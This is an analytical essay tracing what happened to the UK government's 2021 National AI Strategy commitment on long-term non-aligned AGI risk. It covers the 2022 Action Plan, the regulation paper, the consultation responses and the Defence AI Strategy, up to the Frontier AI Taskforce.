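# What followed the UK's 2021 commitment on long-term AGI risk, up to the Frontier AI Taskforce

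## What the government promised in September 2021

On 22 September 2021 the British government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan mostly concerned with skills, investment, computing power and the spread of AI through the economy. The 2021 commitment is a short passage near the end, in which the government wrote that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It promised to assess long-term AI safety across departments, track progress in the field more closely, and work with security agencies, defence and researchers on catastrophic risks.

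In 2023 the government set up a team to study the dangers of the most capable AI models, first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and later the Frontier AI Taskforce. What happened to the 2021 commitment in the meantime is much less clear. The government may have left it dormant; the natural places to look for a follow-up are the progress report on the Strategy and the paper on AI regulation, both issued in July 2022. The commitment may have continued in defence policy, since the Ministry of Defence published its own AI strategy in June 2022. Or it may have helped lead to the Taskforce, through decisions on computing, staff and regulation. Choosing between these accounts requires knowing what the government promised to do, by when, and through whom.

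### The terms and the documents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most of the intellectual tasks that a person can do, while narrow AI does particular tasks. In a later paper on AI, the UK Government wrote that AI systems had historically been able to do only one task or a small range of related ones. Non-aligned AI has goals or behaviour that do not match what people intend. A mild example in a narrow system is a video service's software that learns to promote outrage because outrage keeps people watching. The worry about non-aligned AGI is that its far wider abilities could let it do far greater harm, and that people might find it hard to correct.

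The Strategy's working definition of AI is machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do them. Its two passages on AGI define neither AGI nor the looser phrase "more general AI" that appears beside it. The government therefore left open how capable a system would have to be before the concern applied to it.

The Strategy was a Command Paper, a document that ministers formally present to Parliament. This gave it some standing but no legal force. It was a statement of intent, and the government could drop parts of it without breaking the law. It included a promise of a White Paper on AI regulation, a government document setting out policy proposals, often as a step towards legislation. The Office for AI, the government team in charge of AI policy across departments, published the Strategy and was responsible for delivering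 all of it.

### Two passages on AGI

The earlier passage, headed "The longer term", is in the introductory part of the Strategy. The UK Government began with a warning about forecasts, noting that since the 1950s bursts of excitement about AI had given way to "AI winters", while the promised results stayed about twenty years off. It conceded that AGI may look like science fiction, but said that concern about AI safety and systems not aligned with people was common well beyond the fringes of the field. The qualification that matters most for later events is that the government's "first focus" was on the economic and social outcomes of systems that exist today. Only after stating this did it take what it called a "firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology evolved, to take the possibility of AGI seriously, and to steer AI in a peaceful, human-aligned direction.

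The web version of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* has three footnotes to these sentences. One cites a 2016 *Technology Review* article on existential risk from AI, and another cites *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on keeping AI under human control. The third, on the peaceful, human-aligned direction, cites a 2021 paper on AI ethics by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The sentence with the most active verb in the passage ("direct") is therefore supported by a paper about how an intelligence agency should use AI. The strategy cites the two works on existential risk only for the claim that serious people worry about it.

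The government wrote that full AGI would transform almost every aspect of life, but that many challenges could arrive much sooner. It said AI could change society the way the combustion engine or the internet did, long before any system "wakes up". It also accepted a responsibility to look at both the extreme risks AGI could bring and present threats from technology with civilian and military uses.

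The later passage, "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", closes Pillar 3, the part of the Strategy on governing AI. Unlike the earlier passage, it puts the sentence about taking the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously before the present dangers, which include deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on infrastructure. The government then said it must protect the UK both from people who misuse AI and from risks inherent in "unsafe future versions of the technology itself". The government thus treated the technology as a possible source of danger even when nobody means harm.

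The phrase "first focus" ranks the concern about AGI below current systems without cancelling it. A department short of staff or money could put current systems first and correctly say it was following the Strategy. Later silence about AGI would then be compatible with the 2021 text but not with the specific promises attached to it, so those promises are the better test of whether the government kept its commitment.

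### The promises, their dates and their owners

The promises appear in a summary table at the front of the Strategy, in the prose of the safety passage, and in a list of ten numbered actions at the end of Pillar 3. The table sorts its items into those for the next three months, the next six months, and "12 months and beyond".

| Promise | Where it appears | Deadline | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
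| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning functions to raise government's awareness of AI safety | Summary table | Six months, so about 22 March 2022 | None named |
| Coordinate cross-government processes to assess long-term AI safety and risks, including technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure | Safety passage; action 9 | None | Office for AI |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly | Safety passage | None | "The government" |
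| Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | Summary table; action 10 | 12 months and beyond | None named |
| Consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | Safety passage | None | Central government, with the national security apparatus |
| Review the approach to emerging technologies | Safety passage | None given there | The authors of the coming National Resilience Strategy |

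Horizon scanning means organised monitoring for early signs of future risks or developments. It is the only one of the six with a real deadline, but it is missing from the ten numbered actions, and no department was responsible for it. The Office for AI was clearly responsible for Action 9, but that action had no deadline and no entry of its own in the summary table. Officials may have thought of the two as one piece of work, which the table shortened to "horizon scanning". If so, the work had both a responsible office and a deadline, but this is an inference from the layout, and the government did not say it.

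The government's timescale of "12 months and beyond" implied that results would not come before about September 2022. It had no end date, so the government could not miss it.

The promise on resilience depended on a National Resilience Strategy that did not yet exist. The government had committed to producing one in its Integrated Review, the March 2021 statement of security and foreign policy, and in July it asked the public for evidence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge, prepared a response. The AI Strategy's introduction said that the resilience strategy would deal in part with keeping on top of technological threats, but did not say whether these would include AGI, or even AI.

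Other safety-related lines in the passage were even looser. The government would use its powers under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers intervene in certain business deals, against a small number of "potentially concerning actors". The Ministry of Defence would explain how it develops and uses AI. A national research programme would support safety through its emphasis on AI theory. The first two concerned who controls the technology and how the armed forces use it. Only the third concerned research on making AI systems themselves safe, with safety as a by-product of work on theory.

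### One promise in two wordings

The promise to work with security agencies and researchers is the most ambitious of the six. It appears in two versions, which list the same partners but describe the purpose differently. The summary table says the aim is to understand what public sector actions can "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", while action 10 says it is to understand how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

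Under the table's wording, the officials and researchers would study how the public sector can safely advance AI and mitigate its risks, meaning make them less likely or less severe. Action 10 drops the aim of advancing AI and the limit to the public sector. It also aims to prevent catastrophes, which is a higher standard than mitigating risks, and adds the task of foreseeing them. If the government later paid for computers on which academics could study AI, that might count as delivery under the table's wording, since it could advance AI safely. Under action 10 it would count only if the computers were used for work on foreseeing or preventing catastrophes. It is therefore easier to argue from the table than from action 10 that the commitment helped prepare for what the government did in 2023.

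In both versions, however, the government promised only to work with others to understand how to prevent or mitigate a catastrophe. Neither version mentions AGI, and catastrophic risk from AI could include criminals using capable software to attack the power grid, or a failure in a military system. Most readers would link action 10 to non-aligned AGI because it directly follows action 9, at the end of a passage that opens with AGI. But a project with the security agencies on AI-assisted cyberattacks would have met the wording without anyone discussing AGI.

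### Why fulfilment is hard to judge

Horizon scanning, closer monitoring and the work on catastrophic risks had no named lead. None of the six promises had a budget, and only the National Resilience Strategy required the government to publish anything. The Office for AI was responsible for delivery overall, so work without a named lead fell to it by default. It was a weak lead because much of that work lay with security agencies and the armed forces, and the National AI Strategy describes the Office's role as coordinating, monitoring and enabling.

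Elsewhere in the Strategy, the government made concrete commitments. Within three months, the Ministry of Defence was to publish its AI strategy, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government expert body, was to publish a roadmap on checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. In early 2022, the Office for AI was to produce the White Paper on regulation, setting out the government's position on the risks and harms of AI and a proposal for dealing with them. Anyone can check whether these documents came out on time. A reader could fairly expect the White Paper to mention long-term risk, although the Strategy did not guarantee it.

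Three months earlier, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) had made similar proposals with costs attached. It asked the government for better tracking of AI research at £600,000 a year, a scheme to bring technical experts into government at £1.5 million a year, and a pool of free computing for safety research and other socially beneficial work at £35 million a year. These requests are close enough to the Strategy's wording to suggest influence. The Strategy covered tracking, expertise and research infrastructure but did not commit the sums. It promised to *evaluate* technical expertise and the value of infrastructure, whereas the report had asked the government to fund them.

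Verbs such as "consider" and "work with" also make the commitments hard to check. One meeting between officials and a few academics would satisfy a literal reading of action 10, and so would years of classified work. The lack of any mention in later public documents is therefore only weak evidence that the government did nothing about catastrophic risks. It is stronger evidence that the Office for AI did not assess long-term safety, because that was part of the Office's ordinary business and it had no comparable reason to keep it secret.

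The government promised, in general terms, a way to check its progress. In the introduction to the Strategy it said that "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage would follow "later this year", meaning by the end of December 2021. In the closing chapter it said the same plans were due "in the near future". Officials had been vaguer two weeks before publication, when they told the AI Council, an independent group of experts that advised the government, that the plans would appear "in due course" (AI Council, 2021, minutes of 9 September). The government expected the Council to hold it to account for the actions in the Strategy, but these minutes do not mention AGI or long-term risk. They record that members discussed timing, the coming Spending Review, the document's narrative, benefits for all regions and their own part in delivery. Minutes are summaries, so the subject may have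 come up without being recorded.

The government also pledged to publish quantitative indicators at regular intervals so that the public could follow progress. Such indicators suit investment, graduates or patents, but it is hard to think of one that would show whether central government was treating general AI as a top-level security issue, and the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) does not suggest one. Its publication page lists a single later update, an infographic added on 18 December 2022 to highlight some of the year's achievements. By that description, it was a selection of successes and not a regular series of measurements.

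### How readers received it

People who worked on extreme risks welcomed the text. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Cambridge centre on existential risk, issued a joint statement. They said the government deserved praise for recognising its duty to anticipate and manage the unprecedented risks that a transformative technology may bring. They were delighted by the promise to work with leading researchers and offered their institutions' help. Ord had also been a lead author of *Future Proof* and had urged the government to move in this direction.

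Their praise was conditional on the government funding its commitments in the Spending Review, the Treasury exercise that sets departments' budgets. They counted "boosting compute capacity for academics" among those commitments. That is a generous reading of the summary table, which lists a review of the country's computing needs, due within six months. Jack Aldane's news report for Global Government Forum the next day, *UK makes bid to become global AI superpower* (2021), presented the call for funding as a matter of keeping up with China and the United States, an argument that is not in the joint statement.

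Reactions from outside the field were also friendly, but more cautious about how much had been settled. In *What was in the AI Strategy?*, the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network found it encouraging that the government had explicitly considered long-term risk, but cautioned that it was too early to celebrate because these were "only high-level commitments". In December 2021, Kazim, Almeida and colleagues reviewed the whole Strategy in *Innovation and opportunity* and concluded that it could be read primarily as a "signalling" document.

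## The case that the commitment went dormant: the two papers of July 2022

On 18 July 2022, almost ten months after the Strategy, the British government published two papers on AI. The AI Action Plan reported on progress so far, and the 2022 regulation paper outlined how the government meant to regulate AI, ahead of the promised White Paper. The case that the 2021 commitment went dormant rests mainly on these papers, because they were the first places to look for news of it and neither mentions AGI or catastrophic risk.

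Almost no one has argued explicitly that the commitment went dormant. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman 2025), a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, comes closest. In its account, the government's regulatory focus in 2021 was on bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs, and the Strategy only proposed future work on catastrophic dangers, in a section at the end. Concern that a light-touch approach might not be enough took hold after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The paper does not claim that the promised work never happened, and because its subject is regulation, it would not cover an unpublished project inside the security agencies. The fuller claim, that the civilian side of government stopped acting on its promises about AGI, is an inference from documents.

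### The AI Action Plan

The Action Plan came out more than six months after the promised "detailed and measurable plans" were due, and it mostly reported past work instead. It listed what departments had done since September 2021 under each of the Strategy's three pillars, and ended each list with a short paragraph on the following twelve months. In the foreword, Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, and Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, accurately wrote that it "showcases" the government's work on AI.

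The table below lists the ten numbered actions of Pillar 3 with what the Action Plan contains on each. The expected dates come from the Strategy's summary table, except the White Paper's, which comes from the list of actions. The matching is approximate because the Action Plan's entries aren't numbered to correspond to the actions. Tom Whittaker attempted a similar comparison in *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, and found it "not straightforward".

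| Pillar 3 action | When the Strategy expected it | Entry in the AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National position on regulating AI, in a White Paper | Early 2022 | The Office for AI had published the 2022 regulation paper; the White Paper would follow towards the end of the year |
| 2. Roadmap on AI assurance (checking that systems are trustworthy) | Within 3 months | The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had published it |
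| 3. Pilot of an AI Standards Hub | 6 to 12 months | Pilot announced, led by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI |
| 4. Help to shape international rules and norms | Ongoing | Work in the OECD, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and other bodies; £1 million for international research on data justice |
| 5. Research on trustworthy and transparent AI, through a national research programme | 12 months and beyond | An £8.5 million programme on AI ethics and regulation; no mention of the national programme |
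| 6. Details of how the Ministry of Defence will adopt and use AI | Within 3 months | The Ministry had published a policy statement |
| 7. Cross-government standard on algorithmic transparency | 6 to 12 months, for the preparatory analysis | The Cabinet Office had published the standard and finished the first pilots |
| 8. Updated guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector, with the Alan Turing Institute | 12 months and beyond | None |
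| 9. Coordinated assessment of long-term AI safety and risks | No date; 6 to 12 months if horizon scanning was part of it | None |
| 10. Work with national security, defence and researchers on catastrophic risks | 12 months and beyond | None |

Seven actions have an entry in the Action Plan, though some entries fit only loosely, and the last three have none. Horizon scanning is also missing. The word "risk" never appears, so a reader of the Action Plan alone would not learn that the Strategy had a passage on safety.

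The Action Plan reports on parts of the Strategy's safety passage, but these concern who owns the technology and how the state uses it, not whether future systems might themselves be unsafe. Action 9 included evaluating "the value of research infrastructure", and the UK Government reported that it had launched a review of the country's computing needs and that the Turing Institute had led another on research infrastructure for AI. It listed both under investment and did not connect either to safety. GCHQ was writing internal rules for its own ethical and lawful use of AI. The Ministry of Defence was working with partners on "AI-related global security policy challenges", which is a very broad phrase. The National Security and Investment Act, which the Strategy had offered as a tool against dangerous buyers, appears in the section on talent and investment.

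### How much the silence proves

The Action Plan also has no entry for Action 8, which promised new guidance to help civil servants use AI ethically and safely. This was routine work unrelated to AGI, and nobody had a motive to hide it. The government had scheduled both the guidance and the work on catastrophic risks for "12 months and beyond", and the Action Plan appeared at ten months, so it may have left them out simply because there was nothing to report yet.

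The Action Plan also has gaps outside Pillar 3. Under Pillar 2, the part of the Strategy on spreading AI through the economy, the UK Government had promised seven actions, including launching a national strategy for AI in health and social care in early 2022 and building an open collection of real-world problems for AI developers to work on. The Action Plan has no entry for either, although the health department supplied several other entries. The government evidently left promises out when it had no achievement to display. It is therefore safe to conclude only that by July 2022 the government had nothing on AGI that it wished to show, not that it had done nothing.

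The Action Plan's omission of horizon scanning is harder to excuse. On the earliest reading, the work was due by about March 2022. But the web version of the Strategy gives the middle period of its summary table as the "next 6-12 months", which runs to September 2022, so the work was not strictly late when the Action Plan came out. The UK Government had placed four governance items in that period: the White Paper, the analysis of algorithmic transparency, the Standards Hub and the horizon scanning functions. The Action Plan includes the first three, even though the White Paper was far from finished, but leaves out horizon scanning, the only one of the four that concerned AI safety.

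The paragraph on the coming year also counts against the view that the work was simply not due yet. It covers July 2022 to July 2023, when items marked "12 months and beyond" could be expected to start. The government said its focus under Pillar 3 would be the White Paper, technical standards, consultation and international influence. That list may not be complete, but a department about to begin a serious programme on catastrophic risk would probably have mentioned it.

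The quantitative indicators promised in the Strategy were also delayed again. In the Action Plan the government said it was developing "appropriate metrics" and new baseline data on the size of the AI sector, and would return to this evidence in later editions. It also promised to update the Action Plan every year.

The UK Government's publication page for the Action Plan records only its publication on 18 July 2022, and no later edition appeared there. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that in August 2024 an MP or peer asked the Science Secretary whether he planned to update the National AI Strategy, and the minister Feryal Clark pointed to a new document, the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The lack of a second edition matters more than the gaps in the first, because an Action Plan in July 2023 would have been the natural place to account for actions 8, 9 and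 10 once they were due. Without it, the government never had to say in that series whether it had carried them out, dropped them or handed them to somebody else.

### A framework for uses of AI

Britain had no law written specifically for AI in 2022, though laws on data protection, equality and other matters covered parts of it. In *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) described the problems this caused. Businesses could not always tell which rules applied to them. Regulators' responsibilities overlapped and their powers differed. The data protection regulator could fine a company, for example, but the equality regulator could not. Some risks might fall outside every regulator's remit.

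DCMS proposed to keep the existing regulators and have each deal with AI in its own field. The medicines regulator would look at software that diagnoses illness, and the financial regulator at software that gives investment advice. Under this "context-specific" approach, regulators would judge each use of a program, because the same program may be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. The European Union was instead pursuing a single AI law with a fixed definition of AI.

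The department declined to write a full definition. It named two characteristics that make AI hard for existing rules to handle and left regulators to work out the detail:

- *Adaptiveness* means that a system learns its behaviour from data and does not follow instructions that a person wrote out. People may then find it hard to explain why it produced a given result.
- *Autonomy* means that a system can act without a person's continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for what it does.

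Under the framework's six principles, regulators would ensure that AI is used safely, is technically secure and works as designed, is suitably transparent and explainable, and is used with fairness in mind. They would also ensure that an identifiable person or company answers for it and that people can challenge its results. The principles were non-statutory, so no Act of Parliament would oblige anyone to follow them. Regulators would interpret them and try guidance or voluntary measures first. DCMS saw no need for legislation at that stage but did not rule it out.

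The line that matters most for the 2021 commitment is in the executive summary, where DCMS said it wanted regulators to focus on serious dangers "rather than hypothetical or low risks". It later wrote that they should concentrate on uses with "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk". Under the safety principle, it expected precautions to match the "actual risk" and to be comparable with those for the same activity without AI.

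### Which dangers of language models the government recognised

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text and other data to produce content in reply to a short request. DCMS already knew about them in July 2022, some months before ChatGPT made them famous. A footnote in the regulation paper gives OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA as examples, and the paper discusses the technology in three places.

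The introduction raises the question of how to protect existing rights when companies train language models on material gathered from the web. The second discussion is a table covering two examples of adaptive and autonomous AI, a language model and a self-driving car. For the language model, DCMS listed security and privacy concerns about the training data, inappropriate or harmful output, and the repetition of biases in that data. For the car, it listed risks to "safety and control" in unfamiliar situations, disputes over liability, and opaque decisions. It did not list control as a concern for the language model.

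The third discussion is about an imaginary start-up that has built a customer service product on a language model and wants to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. It holds back because it assumes that complying with several sets of rules will be expensive. The new framework makes regulators' expectations clear, so the firm can spend more on product development and less on lawyers. DCMS had noticed that one language model can spread across many regulated sectors at once, and it treated this as a compliance problem for the firm building on the model. The story leaves out the company that trained the model, and the possibility that one fault in the model could appear in every product built on it. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, a 2023 paper by Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, argued that pressure to weaken checks and tensions with the devolved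 nations would undermine British AI governance, and that the danger was especially high for general-purpose systems affecting several sectors.

All the language model risks in the paper were real, and regulators had good reason to care about them. They come from the text a model gives people or the information it reveals about them. The paper does not include the worries that people concerned with extreme risks would have added, such as a model giving criminals expert help or having abilities its makers did not foresee.

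The regulation paper nonetheless comes close to the idea of non-aligned AI without naming it. DCMS wrote that AI can decide how to achieve a goal in ways that were not programmed "or even foreseen", and concluded that a person or company must therefore be legally liable for it. An AI safety researcher would start from the same observation and ask what happens if the system's way of reaching the goal is harmful and people cannot stop it. The liability rule is sensible for a crashed car or a bad loan decision, but it assumes that a functioning legal system will still exist to apply it, which the extreme risks of AGI put in doubt.

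### Whether "hypothetical" ruled out AGI

In 2022 non-aligned AGI was one of the clearest examples of a hypothetical risk in AI policy. Nobody had built AGI, and no regulator could point to a case of harm from it. DCMS wanted to intervene where there was "clear evidence of real risk". On a plain reading, regulators who followed the request would have left AGI alone. If a danger arrives quickly, though, the evidence may come too late to be useful.

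The framework's design also suggests that the commitment went dormant. DCMS wrote that the risks of AI depend principally on the context of its application, and that government should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. Ten months earlier the government had warned of "unsafe future versions of the technology itself". A non-aligned AGI could be dangerous in any sector, and perhaps inside a laboratory before anyone had applied it. Rules applied to one use at a time have no obvious stage for assessing that danger. DCMS also thought it unlikely that new risks would develop in a consistent way across the whole economy, but a very general system might well create such risks.

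Those who think the commitment survived can reasonably reply that DCMS addressed the word "hypothetical" to regulators. A medicines regulator that spent its budget preparing for AGI would be neglecting its job. The 2021 commitment had given that work to the Office for AI, central government and the security agencies, none of which needed authorisation in a paper on sectoral regulation to continue it. The Strategy itself combined the two attitudes, opening Pillar 3 with a call for rules that address "actual risks and harms" and closing it with the passage on AGI. DCMS also wrote in 2022 that fields with their own approach to AI, such as defence, could continue to develop that approach.

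The regulation paper also mentions long-term risk. In the section on gaps in the law, DCMS mentioned the need to prepare for future risks and to give developers incentives to put safety and robustness first. In the closing pages, on implementation and monitoring, it said that it would consider whether new institutions were necessary to anticipate future challenges, and that its approach would require thought about "an effective and holistic horizon scanning function", so that the framework could address "both immediate and long-term risks". The written statement to Parliament that day committed the government to proportionate steps against existing risks and to being ready to "identify and mitigate new risks as they emerge" (Hansard, *AI: Pro-Innovation Approach to Regulation*, 2022).

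These lines show that DCMS was still willing to consider the future, but they are weak evidence that it was acting on the 2021 commitment. The department did not say what "long-term" meant, and the phrase could as easily cover slow damage to public debate, which it discussed, as AGI, which it did not. It also wrote about horizon scanning as something still to be designed, although the Strategy had promised to establish horizon scanning functions for AI safety by September 2022 at the latest. If one had been running, the officials writing this passage would have had good reason to mention it. The omission is modest evidence that none existed, or at least none that the people working on regulation could use. The government did keep the idea, and Roberts and colleagues list horizon scanning among the central functions proposed in the White Paper of March 2023.

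The stronger conclusion is that DCMS kept AGI off the regulators' list of tasks and did not say whose task it was. If officials thought another part of government was handling it, they could have said so in one sentence, as they did for defence. The Action Plan, published the same day, also named nobody. Each omission can be explained on its own, since the Action Plan was a showcase and the other paper was about regulators, but together the two papers do not show who was responsible for the civilian side of the commitment.

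### What the responses said

DCMS invited comments for ten weeks, until 26 September 2022. One of its six questions asked whether the principles covered the common risks of AI and what, if anything, was missing, which gave critics a chance to raise AGI.

*UK AI Policy Report*, a blog post by one specialist in AI law, was among the earliest responses to point out the problem. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good where many users worry about AI, two days after the regulation paper. The writer took the phrase "actual risk" to mean that the government's safety concerns lay in the present, but said the principle on safety could be read more hopefully, as at least an opening for longer-term concerns. The writer thought the approach generally good, and better than the EU's, but feared that government would end up "shutting the stable door after the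 horse has bolted", because some AI risks leave very little time to respond. The post suggested that organisations with more expertise should send DCMS a response on long-term risk.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, did respond. In *Response to "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI"*, Jess Whittlestone agreed that regulating by context had many advantages. She warned that some harms would fall between regulators, such as those from AI applied to scientific research that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. She also saw a trend towards increasingly general-purpose systems and thought keeping pace with AI progress would be one of the biggest challenges. In the executive summary, she does not use the term AGI or complain that the government had forgotten its promise.

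Whittlestone recommended that a central body, such as the Office for AI, invest in infrastructure for monitoring progress in AI, and that the Office explore methods of foresight. She also wanted the White Paper to consider the problems that foundation models posed for a context-specific approach. Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many purposes, and language models are the best-known kind. The government had already promised in September 2021 to monitor AI progress more precisely and promptly. Whittlestone, a specialist in the field, was now recommending much the same thing as a new investment, which suggests that she had seen little sign of the promised monitoring.

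Most other reactions focused on present-day concerns. Open Rights Group's *ORG response to AI policy paper* (2022) accused the government of encouraging firms to "move fast and break things" while everybody else dealt with the damage. Livingstone, Pothong and Atabey (2022), in *Our consultation response to DCMS's policy paper*, argued for an approach based on children's rights. *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), a briefing from BCS, the professional body for computing, reports an expert's doubts about whether the data protection and communications regulators could handle the extra work, and his warning that lightly regulated activities such as recruitment might escape regulation altogether. Commentators cited in Lewis Silkin's *UK government calls for evidence on light touch approach to regulating AI* (2022) were disappointed to find nothing specific on employment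 or health and safety.

The AI Council, which the government expected to hold it to account for the Strategy, offered no public criticism at the launch. Wendy Hall, its acting chair, welcomed "important early steps" in the UK government's press release, *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation* (2022). No one would expect a complaint in a press release, so her quotation is weak evidence of what Council members thought in private. But the reactions help to explain how the AGI promises could fade without a public dispute. The people who asked about long-term risk were few and mostly polite, while the louder critics had other, more immediate grievances.

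### The White Paper's delay and the changes of minister

The White Paper was supposed to set out the government's position on the risks and harms of AI, so its delay postponed the government's best opportunity to restate, revise or withdraw its concern about AGI.

| Date | Expected timing of the White Paper | Prime minister | Minister in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Early 2022 | Boris Johnson | Nadine Dorries |
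| 2022, before the Action Plan | Summer 2022 | Boris Johnson | Nadine Dorries |
| 18 July 2022 | Late 2022 | Boris Johnson, after announcing his resignation | Nadine Dorries |
| December 2022 or soon after | DCMS still drafting | Rishi Sunak | Michelle Donelan |
| 29 March 2023 | Published | Rishi Sunak | Michelle Donelan |

The summer date comes from a government presentation hosted by the Foundation for Science and Technology. One slide lists the White Paper as due "as per the commitment, in Summer 2022", although the commitment had been for early 2022. Linkomies reported in *UK AI developments* that DCMS was still drafting it around the end of the year. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, wrote that it came out "after some delay", and JD Supra's *The UK's New AI Proposals* (2023) reports that feedback on the 2022 regulation paper informed the White Paper.

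The government was in turmoil when the two papers appeared. Johnson had announced his resignation eleven days earlier, on 7 July 2022, and Chris Philp, the minister responsible for digital policy, had resigned the same day. His replacement, Damian Collins, launched the papers. Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September. She moved Kwarteng to the Treasury and gave Dorries's job to Donelan, so both ministers who had signed the Action Plan had left their posts within two months of publishing it. Sunak took over on 25 October, and Paul Scully then replaced Collins. The consultation opened under Johnson and closed under Truss, and Sunak was in office by the time DCMS was finishing the White Paper.

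The turmoil in Downing Street cannot explain most of the delay. If "early 2022" means the end of March, the White Paper was about a year late. By 18 July the government had already moved the target to late 2022, which accounts for roughly nine of those twelve months. Johnson and Dorries had been in office up to that point. Only the last three months or so came after the changes of prime minister. A University of Oxford politics blog observed that the civil service had kept developing AI policy through the turmoil.

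Ministerial turnover is an even weaker explanation for the silence about AGI in July. Dorries and Kwarteng signed the forewords to both the Strategy and the Action Plan, so no new minister had discarded a predecessor's promise. But Dorries had been culture secretary for only a week when the Strategy came out, and officials had been discussing its publication with the AI Council before she arrived. Much of the text must therefore date from the time of her predecessor, Oliver Dowden, and she may never have had much attachment to a few sentences near the end. After September 2022, the ministers in charge had not signed the promises at all. The work on regulation had a team, a consultation and a White Paper to finish, and it continued under three prime ministers. Horizon scanning and the work on catastrophic risks had no named lead in the Strategy and no entry in the Action Plan where a new minister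 might have seen them.

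## The case that it continued in defence policy: the Defence AI Strategy of June 2022

The two papers of July 2022 came from the civilian side of government. In the National AI Strategy, the government had also named defence as a partner in the work on catastrophic risks and given the Ministry of Defence three months to set out how it would use AI. The Ministry published its own AI strategy on 15 June 2022, almost six months late. It said it would keep a broad view of the threats from AI, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. Neither July paper makes a similar commitment.

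The case that the 2021 commitment survived in defence rests on more than those few words. In the foreword to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, called it "a key element of the National AI Strategy". The phrase about existential risk is in the executive summary as well as the body of the text, and the Ministry wanted all senior leaders in defence to read it. The Ministry also counted research centres that study extreme risks as one of the country's strengths in AI. Like the case that the commitment went dormant, this one is an inference from documents. The Ministry did not say anywhere in the strategy that the sentence was its answer to the promise of September 2021.

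### Four objectives and two offices

The Ministry set itself four objectives and gave each a chapter:

1. Make defence "AI ready" by training people, improving data and providing enough computing power.
2. Adopt AI quickly and widely for military advantage.
3. Strengthen the British companies and universities that develop AI for defence and security.
4. Shape AI's development around the world to promote security, stability and democratic values.

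The sentence on existential risk comes under the strategy's fourth objective. The first three are about getting more AI into the armed forces, where over 200 research and development programmes were already under way, on subjects from drone swarms to predicting when equipment will need repair.

The Ministry wrote that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Individual commands and departments would do most of the work, and two offices would keep it consistent. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, set up in 2018, handled policy on behalf of the second permanent secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior civil servants. This included ethics, questions that affected several parts of the Ministry, and "risk thresholds", meaning how much risk was acceptable. The new Defence AI Centre handled research and technical matters, such as shared tools, skills, and projects that served more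 than one part of the armed forces.

Defence Digital, the Ministry's digital branch, announced that the centre was operational in *The Defence AI Centre* (2022), a blog post of 31 July. The centre's three functions were to champion AI, to help the rest of defence use it, and to develop new projects. Its chief, Air Commodore David Rowland, told Forces News (2022) that its work would play "a fundamental role in defence modernisation". The centre is hard to credit to the 2021 commitment because it traces its own origin to the Integrated Review of March 2021, six months before the National AI Strategy.

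Under this division of labour, existential risk would have been a matter for the policy unit, which dealt with risk thresholds, but the Ministry did not assign it to the unit by name. The tasks it listed for policy staff included a task force on the use of AI in military operations, and work with the Office for AI on policy and legal questions to support "timely Defence adoption". The Defence AI Strategy mentions the Office several times, in connection with skills, suppliers, investment and regulation, but never in connection with the promised assessment of long-term AI safety.

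### The dangers in chapter 5

Chapter 5, on the fourth objective, contains most of what the Ministry had to say about how AI could make the world less safe.

| Danger | How the Ministry described it | What it said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of military AI | States may pass advanced AI to armed groups | Monitor technology trends; restrict the movement of important components, hardware and data; use existing export and arms controls |
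| Accidents and misjudgement | Systems may malfunction or behave unexpectedly at high speed, and other countries may misread what they see | Develop codes of conduct with allies; share testing methods; talk to potential adversaries |
| Reduced human control | More autonomous platforms could create "spirals of violence and escalation" | The same measures as for accidents |
| Nuclear instability | AI could speed up a crisis, though better analysis could also prevent mistakes | Keep "human political control" of British nuclear weapons; encourage other nuclear states to do the same |
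| Extreme and existential risks | No description | Maintain a broad perspective; adapt risk management to the uncertainty |

The Ministry wrote about losing control in battle, where two sides' fast autonomous systems could react to one another and escalate a clash before commanders could stop it. The worry about non-aligned AGI is instead that a single system pursues a goal nobody intended and people cannot correct it. The Ministry's explanations for unexpected behaviour were human intent, bad interactions between systems, interference by an attacker, or faulty equipment. It did not list the possibility that a system works well but pursues the wrong goal.

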